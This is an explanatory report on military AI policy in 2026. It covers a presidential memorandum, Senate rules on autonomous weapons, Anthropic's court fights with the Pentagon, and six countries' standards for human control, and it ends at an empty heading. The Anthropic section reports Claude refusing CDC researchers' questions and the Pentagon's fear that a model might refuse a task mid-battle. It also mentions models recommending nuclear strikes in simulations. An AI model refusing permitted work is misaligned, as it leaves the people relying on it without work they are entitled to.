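On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year after that.

The memorandum gives little detail on what the new directive should contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop. The memorandum allows the Pentagon to keep its old standard but doesn't require it to.

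The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically alter the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. A supporter could point to the memorandum's other deadlines, including one of 120 days for standard methods of testing national security AI, and to its call for a test range if Congress provides the money.

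In a July article in Just Security, Tan recommended using the update to tighten the definitions. People routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and now also talk of "agentic warfare".

Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Unless a new version has taken effect, the 2023 rules still apply. If the Pentagon releases one, the list of exemptions and the waiver are worth reading first, because a small change there could remove many attack drones from senior review while leaving the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in place.

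### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of these rules came from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

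| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force |
| Supervision | A condition of the exemptions for defensive weapons | Every covered system must allow it |
| Termination | The weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot stay within its limits | Ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
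| Records | Data sources and technology that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Realistic tests for every weapon | Criteria in law, and a duty for the independent test office |
| Incidents | Data collection after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | No AI or autonomy in a decision to launch or detonate |
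| Senior reviews | Internal policy | Law |

The supervision rule would make the greatest difference if the Pentagon applied it strictly. A drone that searches for targets under heavy jamming has no link that would let anyone watch or stop it. Lawyers might argue that a timer satisfies the rule because it ends the mission, but a timer does not let a person intervene. Congress would have to decide whether a timer is enough or leave that decision to the Pentagon.

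The record-keeping requirement would make it easier to prove who or what chose a target. It would work well for a ship's defences, which survive to be examined, but less well for a drone that explodes on impact.

An incident repository would cost little and probably be very useful. Near misses are far more common than disasters, but a single unit may see only one. If 30 units each report that a program once mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, engineers can see that the fault recurs and fix it. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, and they are unlikely to do so if reports end careers. The committee also wants the independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut, to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions.

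The nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate. It does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would prohibit. A language model could probably still recommend a nuclear strike to an officer, as models did in the crisis simulations, as long as a person made the decision.

Like Gillibrand, Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee took substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, but its text on domestic surveillance is less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

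None of this was law in early December. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final defence bill. Negotiators could keep the rules on autonomy, weaken them, or drop them to save the rest of the bill. If the bill fails, Reed and Coons can try again from January, when they will be in the majority, though a new bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Anthropic's two limits

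Since 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the Anthropic language model that later helped to plan the strikes on Iran. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

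In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Tests could support or refute the claim about reliability. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" offered too little protection. Better software would not resolve that objection. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another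 supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a company should have no veto over lawful operations. It worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of a battle and that people might die as a result. Michael gave a more practical reason on television in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, and that they cannot rely on software whose terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are broader than the two the California court found were still in dispute.

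On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps untrustworthy suppliers out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

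Anthropic refused, and 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Claude was still in use when the war with Iran began the next day.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that the Pentagon had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to the model after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason was a lack of trust, which it attributed to the company's statements in the press. The judge accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier,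 but found that the government had acted unlawfully by going much further, including by banning defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority therefore needed no evidence of hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

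According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The refusals are weak evidence about military use, because the agency was using the commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic's statement is more relevant, because it shows that the contract could have obstructed a commander. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

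Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge in the majority said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The judge meant this to support the Pentagon's case for excluding Claude, but it also supports Amodei's case for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, because a model that behaves unexpectedly might pick the wrong target as well as refuse an order.

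Both rulings can stand, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts while the California injunction continues to block the broader measures. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once to put contractors who use Claude at risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.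 The court's ruling will concern the Pentagon's power over suppliers and will not settle whether autonomous weapons are safe enough to use.

### Who should set the limits?

A supplier knows things about its model that a buyer may not, such as the conditions in which it tends to fail. But the limits a supplier sets on use cover only its own product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so a limit may last only until the military switches to another vendor's software. Anthropic also had no way to check whether the military complied. Its executives are unelected, which is a serious objection if the supplier is hard to replace in wartime. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military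 uses, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

NSPM-11 is meant to remove suppliers' control altogether. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A ban on remote off-switches is reasonable, because a hacker or a hostile new owner could use one too. But agencies must also end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A company might then hesitate to report that its model is unfit for some task, which a reviewer under Directive 3000.09 would need to know.

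The executive has the strongest claim to decide on individual weapons because it has the secret test results and the intelligence, and its commanders answer for what happens. But its record in 2026 suggests that it should not decide everything alone. The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public, asked for deep cuts to its independent testers, and seems to have missed the president's deadline for the directive.

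A statute would apply to every supplier and to the next defence secretary as well as this one, though Congress is slow and can't sensibly write an error rate for each drone into law. At present, a supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause has no guarantee that the Pentagon will keep the directive's reviews, because they are only policy. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's rules, a use that broke them would be unlawful, so the clause would no longer cover it. Suppliers would then have less reason to negotiate their own limits on autonomous weapons.

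The same approach would do less to limit surveillance. NSPM-11 already forbids unlawful surveillance, but Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is lawful because the law is old. A contract clause could restrict one company's model, but only Congress could change the law for all companies. On surveillance, the Senate committee chose the less specific text.

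## How do other military powers set the balance?

Britain, France, Japan, China, Russia and India all promise that people will stay responsible for the use of force, but some have published much more than others about how they will ensure this. Britain and Japan have internal rules detailed enough to compare with the Pentagon's directive. France has defined the weapons it renounces, and India has a framework for evaluating military AI. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian policy comes from papers that diplomats wrote for the Geneva talks, and those papers do not bind engineers or drone crews.

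The searching drone described earlier is a useful test for all six. Its operator sets only an area, a time limit and a target type before launch.

### United Kingdom

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's basic policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry says real-time supervision may be too slow, for example, when a ship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles. The policy therefore does not require a person to approve each attack, and the searching drone could satisfy it if the box and the time limit were tight enough.

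The UK Ministry of Defence then issued detailed rules for staff in November 2024, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its standard is "meaningful human control", the phrase treaty supporters favour, but exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement". Britain thus uses the phrase without accepting some supporters' view that people must exercise control while the weapon is in use.

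Britain's JSP 936 covers much more than the American directive, which seems to leave out software that is not a weapon. The British rules apply to programs that recognise objects in surveillance images, so they would cover a British version of Maven. They also apply to tools that propose courses of action, and even to language models for personnel work.

Staff must assess the ethical risks of an AI project at the outset, and again whenever a material change alters the overall risk. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, they must assess the impact on people in each one. The risk rating determines who must approve the project. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and moderate and minor ones stay with the command or agency that runs the project.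 AI in weapons gets special attention, and the ministry's central AI policy unit must see any project whose ethical risk warrants top-level ownership.

The rating measures "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is normal practice in safety engineering, but it makes the level of scrutiny depend on the project team's confidence in its own safeguards. A team that overrates its operators' ability to catch mistakes will give its system a lower rating, so a less senior person will approve it.

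The ministry also distinguishes between "must", which is compulsory, and "should", which is recommended. A system that presents unacceptable ethical risks "must" be halted. When a program advises an operator, staff "should" identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. The rule most relevant to a failure like the one reported at Minab is therefore only a recommendation.

Projects that can't meet the compulsory requirements of JSP 936 may tailor them if they assess and manage the added risk. A cover note describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. By 2025 every major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary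 a yearly statement of ethical assurance. The ratings and approvals of individual weapons are not public, so outsiders can't check how often the officers refuse anything.

### What Britain rules out

Britain has no list of prohibited weapons. The Ministry of Defence argues that a system's compliance depends on how it works, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers could modify them until they comply. Officials can therefore reject a particular design, but the only category they rule out is weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed this as a firm limit but complained that it lacked detail.

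The UK government has told the United Nations that it does not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems", which it defines as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. This assurance rules out less than it seems to, because if setting a weapon's limits counts as involvement, almost any weapon that a British officer deliberately launches falls outside the definition.

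Britain's description of autonomy is also unusually demanding. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told a parliamentary committee that the government's older wording, under which an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent", seemed to cover only highly sophisticated machines of the future. JSP 936 is less demanding and requires only that a system act on high-level goals and choose among courses of action, but it still classes machines that perform only pre-programmed actions as automated. A Harpy might therefore count as automated under British policy, although it is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

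### The British argument of 2026

In early June 2026, the Financial Times reported that some British officials wanted to make human involvement in targeting optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care. The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes both passages. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

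How big a change this would be depends on what "optional" means. If the officials wanted weapons to strike without real-time approval, the 2022 policy already allows that. If they wanted weapons with no human involvement at all, including limits set in advance, they would be removing the only restriction Britain has set. Carns's words fit the first reading better, although he seems to have thought the existing rule was stricter than it is.

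Carns and the defence secretary, John Healey, had both resigned by the end of June, according to AP's *Britain sets out a plan for future defense* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), a spending plan published on 30 June, promises "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use. It also describes a new task force that will develop AI-enabled swarms, among other things, and has special "permissions and operating freedoms" so that delivery can match the speed of development. The frameworks could be stricter or looser than JSP 936, which the ministry has to review at least every two years anyway.

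The UK Ministry of Defence began a separate review in February 2026. Its *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) called for evidence on how to simplify regulation, and cited the aim of a system "as permissive and simple as possible". According to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), the review covers safety-related and operational rules for developing, testing and deploying autonomous systems. It need not affect the standard of human involvement, though easier testing rules could help manufacturers find faults earlier and sell faster.

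Andy Burnham's new government has so far kept the old formula. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement, and that people must remain responsible and accountable for the use of force. Britain also joined the consensus in Geneva on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons, although it had earlier considered existing law sufficient.

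Britain's reviewers may have more trouble with foreign software than with the wording of their policy. In August 2026 Burnham agreed a deal for Britain to train its military AI on data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs, and in September he announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) points out that British evaluators' access to the leading American models depends on trust and goodwill, and calls for mandatory testing. JSP 936 can require evidence that a system is reliable, but a reviewer who cannot examine the underlying model must rely on the supplier for much of it.

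### France

France bases its policy on a distinction between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons, which the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body to the armed forces ministry, set out in an April 2021 opinion. The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond the framework people have given it, and can act without any human commander assessing the situation. France renounces such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and engage targets by itself, but only within limits that a commander has set and that it cannot change.

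The searching drone is partially autonomous under this definition, so France could use it. The ICRC would call the same drone an autonomous weapon. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said in 2019 that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. The policy that followed does not require a person to choose each target, although her words sound like a promise that one would.

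The French ban is still more than a formality. A drone sent to find tanks might find none and decide by itself to attack a convoy of lorries instead. France could not field a drone able to do that, because it would be changing its own rules of engagement. Engineers could build one, and a commander whose drones kept finding no tanks might want it. The ban would also cover software that keeps learning during a mission if it could widen its own limits.

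The standard of human control therefore depends on who sets the limits and whether the machine can change them. This is easier to test than "appropriate judgment" because an engineer can inspect a program and try to find out whether it can add a target type or leave its area, although this is hard to prove for a complex learned model. But the French distinction sets no maximum area or mission length. A commander could allow a weapon to operate across 400 square kilometres for ten hours, and it would still count as partially autonomous as long as it kept to those limits.

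The committee advises and does not approve weapons. France is a party to Additional Protocol I, so the ministry must legally review each new weapon under Article 36. The state procurement agency also tests equipment before the forces accept it. France does not appear to have published a set of approval levels like Britain's, or the results of its reviews. Outsiders can therefore read the definition but can't see how officials apply it to a borderline drone.

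Japan's Ministry of Defense surveys other countries in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) and describes France as opposed even to research and development on fully autonomous lethal weapons. France's defense ethics committee was a little more permissive and wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy that used such weapons.

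France's main recent change at home was the creation in 2024 of a defence ministry agency, AMIAD, to develop AI and spread it across the forces. War on the Rocks notes that France is also pursuing its own AI and cloud computing, partly because allies worry about depending on American suppliers. A state that trains its own model can at least examine the training data, which makes any later review more meaningful.

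France wants to turn its distinction into international rules. With Germany and five other European states, it proposed in 2022 to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In September 2025 it was among 42 states that said the Geneva draft was ready for negotiation, while Britain stayed silent, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. French and British domestic standards would permit much the same weapons, so the two countries disagreed mainly over whether to bind themselves and others to international rules.

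### Japan

Gen Nakatani, then Japan's defence minister, announced the guideline on 6 June 2025. He said the ministry wanted to use AI because warfare was changing and the population was falling rapidly (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). Japan had been working on military AI since the mid-2010s, but Yamaguchi (2026) says the work gained real momentum with the ministry's July 2024 AI strategy and this guideline.

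The guideline requires an "appropriate level of human judgment" within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, or any weapon that troops could not use lawfully. It sorts projects as follows:

1. If the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive power, the system is low-risk. The project office checks its own work at progress meetings.
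2. If the output does affect such a function, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project starts. The panel considers the law of armed conflict, domestic law and the role of people, and if the concept fails, the ministry cancels the project.
3. If the concept passes, the system is high-risk. Specialists in the ministry then review it at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation, and consult outside experts when necessary.

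The best feature of Japan's procedure is its early legal review. A weapon is much easier to refuse at the concept stage than after the ministry has spent money on it and a company depends on the contract. The Pentagon also reviews weapons before formal development, but its deputy secretary can waive that review in an emergency. The Japanese guideline has no explicit waiver, though it allows officials to design each project flexibly.

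On the technical side, reviewers have to ask whether the design lets the operator intervene at the right time and to the right degree, whether it includes measures against excessive reliance on the AI, and whether the developers tested it with data that simulate real operations. An appendix recommends tools that the Pentagon published, including a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. The survey doesn't measure whether operators catch the system's errors, so it can't replace an exercise with planted errors.

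Japan would classify the searching drone as high-risk. The drone would probably not fail automatically, since an operator sets its area, time and target type and it therefore does not work "completely" without people. The panel would have to decide whether the operator's control amounts to an appropriate level of judgment, and the guideline gives no example that settles the question.

Some weapons and software may fall outside the strict procedure. The guideline covers only machine learning, so a drone that used hand-written rules to find radars would be exempt. It applies to research and development, and mainly to prototypes, so a finished drone that Japan bought abroad would not go through these reviews. It is less clear how the guideline would classify a program that recommends targets on a separate computer. One could argue that its output affects the weapons that later strike, or that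 it has no destructive function of its own and is therefore low-risk. Under the second reading, Japan would leave a tool like Maven to self-assessment.

The Japan Times raised the more basic concern that objectivity is hard to guarantee when ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The reviews also depend on how much data companies will disclose when it involves their intellectual property. Outsiders can't check either point because the ministry does not publish the reviews.

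The pressure on the guideline now comes largely from Japan's ally, the United States. In September 2026 Japan's defense ministry presented an analysis of the Iran war that concluded AI had made American targeting faster and far more efficient. An official warned that cooperation would be difficult if Japan's Self-Defense Forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wants maximum use of AI while keeping people involved. These aims can conflict, because if the United States sets the pace of a campaign, it also determines how much time Japanese officers have for their part of the work.

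### China

China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, which sounds stricter than the British position. The ban would cover very little. In a position paper for the Geneva talks that April, China listed five basic characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
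- it can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

A second paper, in 2022, called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable". China described a weapon that has all five together, so a weapon that lacks one of them appears to fall outside the ban. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, because it would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy, and indiscriminate killing is already illegal. China also said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using such weapons, but it did not extend this to developing them.

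The 2022 paper also described "acceptable" weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time and use them lawfully. Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than anything in the British, French or Japanese rules. The searching drone would fail this test if jamming cut its link, but it would not be "unacceptable" either, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn. Many of the weapons that armed forces most want, such as drones that keep working under jamming, fall between the two categories, and China has not publicly explained how it would treat them. The Harpy, a radar-hunting drone with no link to its operator that China bought from Israel in the 1990s, seems to fall there too.

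China's later statements have taken the same position. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China asked states, especially major powers, to act prudently, keep weapons under human control and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. It repeated much of this in an arms-control white paper in November 2025. The call for restraint could be self-serving, since China is trying to catch up with the United States, but it may also be sincere, because a weaker power has more to fear from an arms race it might lose.

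China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has to review the legality of new weapons. But it does not appear to have published who carries out these reviews, when they take place, or whether they have ever led it to reject a weapon.

Chinese military writing gives a different impression from the diplomacy. Chinese strategists describe a progression from mechanised warfare to "informatized" warfare, in which networks and data decide the outcome, and then to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI decides it by helping one side perceive, decide and act faster than the other. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2017 the American analyst Elsa Kania drew attention to a Chinese military scholar, Chen Hanghui, who expected a battlefield "singularity", when human thinking could no longer keep up with the speed of combat. If he was right, a power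 to suspend weapons at any time would be of little use.

Such writing is not a reliable guide to policy, because officers and scholars publish to explore ideas and many of them disagree. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The party leadership also has reason to dislike uncontrollable weapons, because it insists on political control of the armed forces. This could make China cautious about delegating decisions to machines, or keener to delegate them to machines than to junior officers. Neither the journals nor the diplomats' papers show which tendency is stronger in Chinese units. The televised swarm demonstration doesn't either, because viewers could not tell what the soldier was able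 to stop.

### The nuclear understanding between China and the United States

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. It was their first joint statement of this kind.

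The understanding is a political statement, not a treaty. It doesn't define human control or provide for inspections or a complaints procedure. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that might inform that decision. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because an early-warning program had misread a satellite image would still comply with the understanding.

Verification would be very difficult in any case. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not easily confirm that a command system has no automatic mode. Neither country would let the other read its code, and even if it did, an engineer might change the code the next day.

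The statement still has some value because it commits both sides to a principle that generals and officials can cite at home when someone proposes automation. It also gives diplomats a starting point for practical steps, such as telling each other which parts of warning and command remain manual. Britain has made a comparable commitment to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, as Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reported in 2024. The American half of the Lima understanding may become firmer, because the Senate committee's defence bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but China has not publicly proposed a similar law.

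### Russia

Russia maintains that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that states need no new treaty. It has told the Geneva group that its defence ministry adopted in 2022 a concept for developing and using AI-enabled weapons. Russian diplomats have summarised the concept's principles, but the working rules for how officers apply them are not public.

Russia's standard is that people should control the weapon, in a form that each state chooses. In its papers, Russia mentions forms such as limits on targets, time and area; reliable design; and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. These resemble the measures in the Geneva draft, but Russia treats them as options, so a commander could drop the off-switch and rely on the time limit alone. Britain's policy also lets officials choose between forms of control, but requires them to find one that gives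 meaningful human control and to record who is responsible.

Russia narrows its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in an unusual way, by excluding ordnance. A 2022 Russian paper describes such a weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. Ordnance normally means munitions, and a drone that explodes on impact is arguably a munition. The definition could therefore exclude the cheap attack drones that Russia uses most, even if they search for targets on their own.

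Russia has not ruled out anything that existing law allows. It is a party to Additional Protocol I and supports national legal reviews, but it does not publish who conducts its reviews or what they find. Its diplomats also argue that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do, because machines do not panic or take revenge. This is possible in principle, but machines also do not hesitate when something looks wrong, and Russia has published no test results showing which effect is larger.

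The main recent change is Russia's formation of a separate branch for unmanned systems, announced in November 2025. The strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 could be compatible with Russia's stated policy whether the operators chose the petrol station as the target or chose only an area of the city, because Moscow could probably call either choice human control. The strike therefore shows how little Russia's standard on autonomy requires, not that Russia broke it. Whether the attack was lawful is a separate question that depends on what the attackers knew about the station and the people near it.

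### India

India also opposes a binding treaty, which it considers premature. It worries that new rules could stigmatise a technology with many uses, and it wants talks to stay in Geneva, where decisions need every state's agreement. India has hostile neighbours with advanced weapons and does not want to give up options that Pakistan or China might keep. It may also want to avoid rules written mainly by countries that already have the technology.

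At home, India's main document is a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, known as ETAI. General Anil Chauhan, then the chief of defence staff, launched it on 17 October 2024. The state defence research organisation developed it for people who build and assess AI for the armed forces. It has five principles:

- reliability and robustness;
- safety and security;
- transparency;
- fairness;
- privacy.

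Human control is not one of ETAI's five principles. An evaluator might consider it under safety, but an unsupervised drone could in theory recognise tanks reliably, resist hacking and keep good records. ETAI therefore measures something different from the British or Japanese standard. A good reliability test would be valuable, but passing it would not show that a person had judged the attack.

India has published no single formula for human control comparable to those of the other powers. In Geneva, it accepts that people must remain responsible and that international humanitarian law applies. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it has no treaty duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. A ministerial council and a project agency have overseen defence AI since 2019, but public descriptions of these bodies do not show who could stop a weapon on legal grounds, or at what stage.

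The searching drone would break no specific Indian rule. India, like China, has bought Harpys, so it already owns weapons that choose their own targets. It has also begun using AI in operations. A senior general said in October 2025 that the army had used AI tools to combine intelligence and assess threats in the fighting with Pakistan that May. India has not published an ETAI evaluation of those tools, and outsiders can't tell whether the army did one before using them.

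### Differences of wording and of substance

| State | Main text | Standard of human control | Who reviews, and when | Ruled out | Hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Policy of 2022; JSP 936 of 2024 | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Commands, committees or top officials, depending on risk; at the outset and after material changes | Weapons without such involvement; no list | Ratings and approvals of individual systems |
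| France | Ethics committee's opinion of 2021 | Commanders set limits that the weapon cannot change | Ministry, through legal review and testing before use | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | How officials treat borderline weapons |
| Japan | Guideline of 2025 | "Appropriate level of human judgment" | Ministry panels; before the project and at milestones | Lethal weapons "completely without human involvement" | How officials classify projects, and what they cancel |
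| China | Geneva papers of 2018 and 2022 | Human control, with power to suspend at any time | No published procedure | Weapons with all five characteristics | Reviews, and control in actual units |
| Russia | Concept of 2022; Geneva papers | Human control in a form each state chooses | No published procedure | Nothing beyond existing law | Working rules, reviews and settings used in combat |
| India | ETAI framework of 2024 | Human responsibility; no single formula | Developers and evaluators; no published approval stages | Nothing beyond existing law | Evaluations, and any legal reviews |

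The words "judgment", "involvement" and "control" matter less than their prominence in diplomacy suggests. Britain, France, Japan and Russia could all accept limits set before launch as a form of human control, and India has no published rule against doing so. Only China describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, but it has not said that it bans weapons that people can't suspend. The searching drone could therefore enter service in any of the six countries, at least for use against tanks.

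Promises not to build "fully autonomous" weapons also rule out little, because each government defines the term so that its likely weapons fall outside it. France comes closest to a real prohibition, because its definition covers machines that can rewrite their own limits, which engineers could build and a commander might want. China's definition includes learning too, but a weapon must also have four other characteristics to qualify.

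The differences in procedure are substantive. Japan's guideline requires the ministry to cancel a project that fails its first legal and policy review, and Britain's rules require staff to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. China, Russia and India have published nothing comparable. Britain's rules also clearly cover software that recommends targets, which the Japanese guideline may leave to self-assessment. Whether the rules cover such software probably affects more lives than how they define an autonomous weapon, because decision support already contributes to far more strikes.

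States also differ substantively in whether they accept outside limits, and this does not follow from their domestic standards. France and Britain would allow similar weapons, but France has worked for binding rules for years, while Britain only recently stopped treating existing law as enough. A treaty would change little about how France designs drones, but it would make the 2021 distinction harder for a later French government to abandon. By contrast, a British minister can replace JSP 936 without a vote in Parliament.

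Published rules in Britain and Japan at least let outsiders ask precise questions. British MPs could ask how many AI weapons received the highest risk rating, and Japan's Diet could ask how many projects the legal panel has cancelled. The governments could answer both questions without revealing how a weapon works.

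## What do think tanks recommend, and where do they disagree?

The published rules of the big military powers differ mainly in procedure, and most think-tank proposals are also about procedure: who tests a system, who approves it and what happens when it fails. Very few think-tank researchers want armed forces to give up AI. Few seem to have measured whether their proposals work, because armed forces rarely let outsiders test weapons or watch targeting staff.

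### The Global Commission's recommendations

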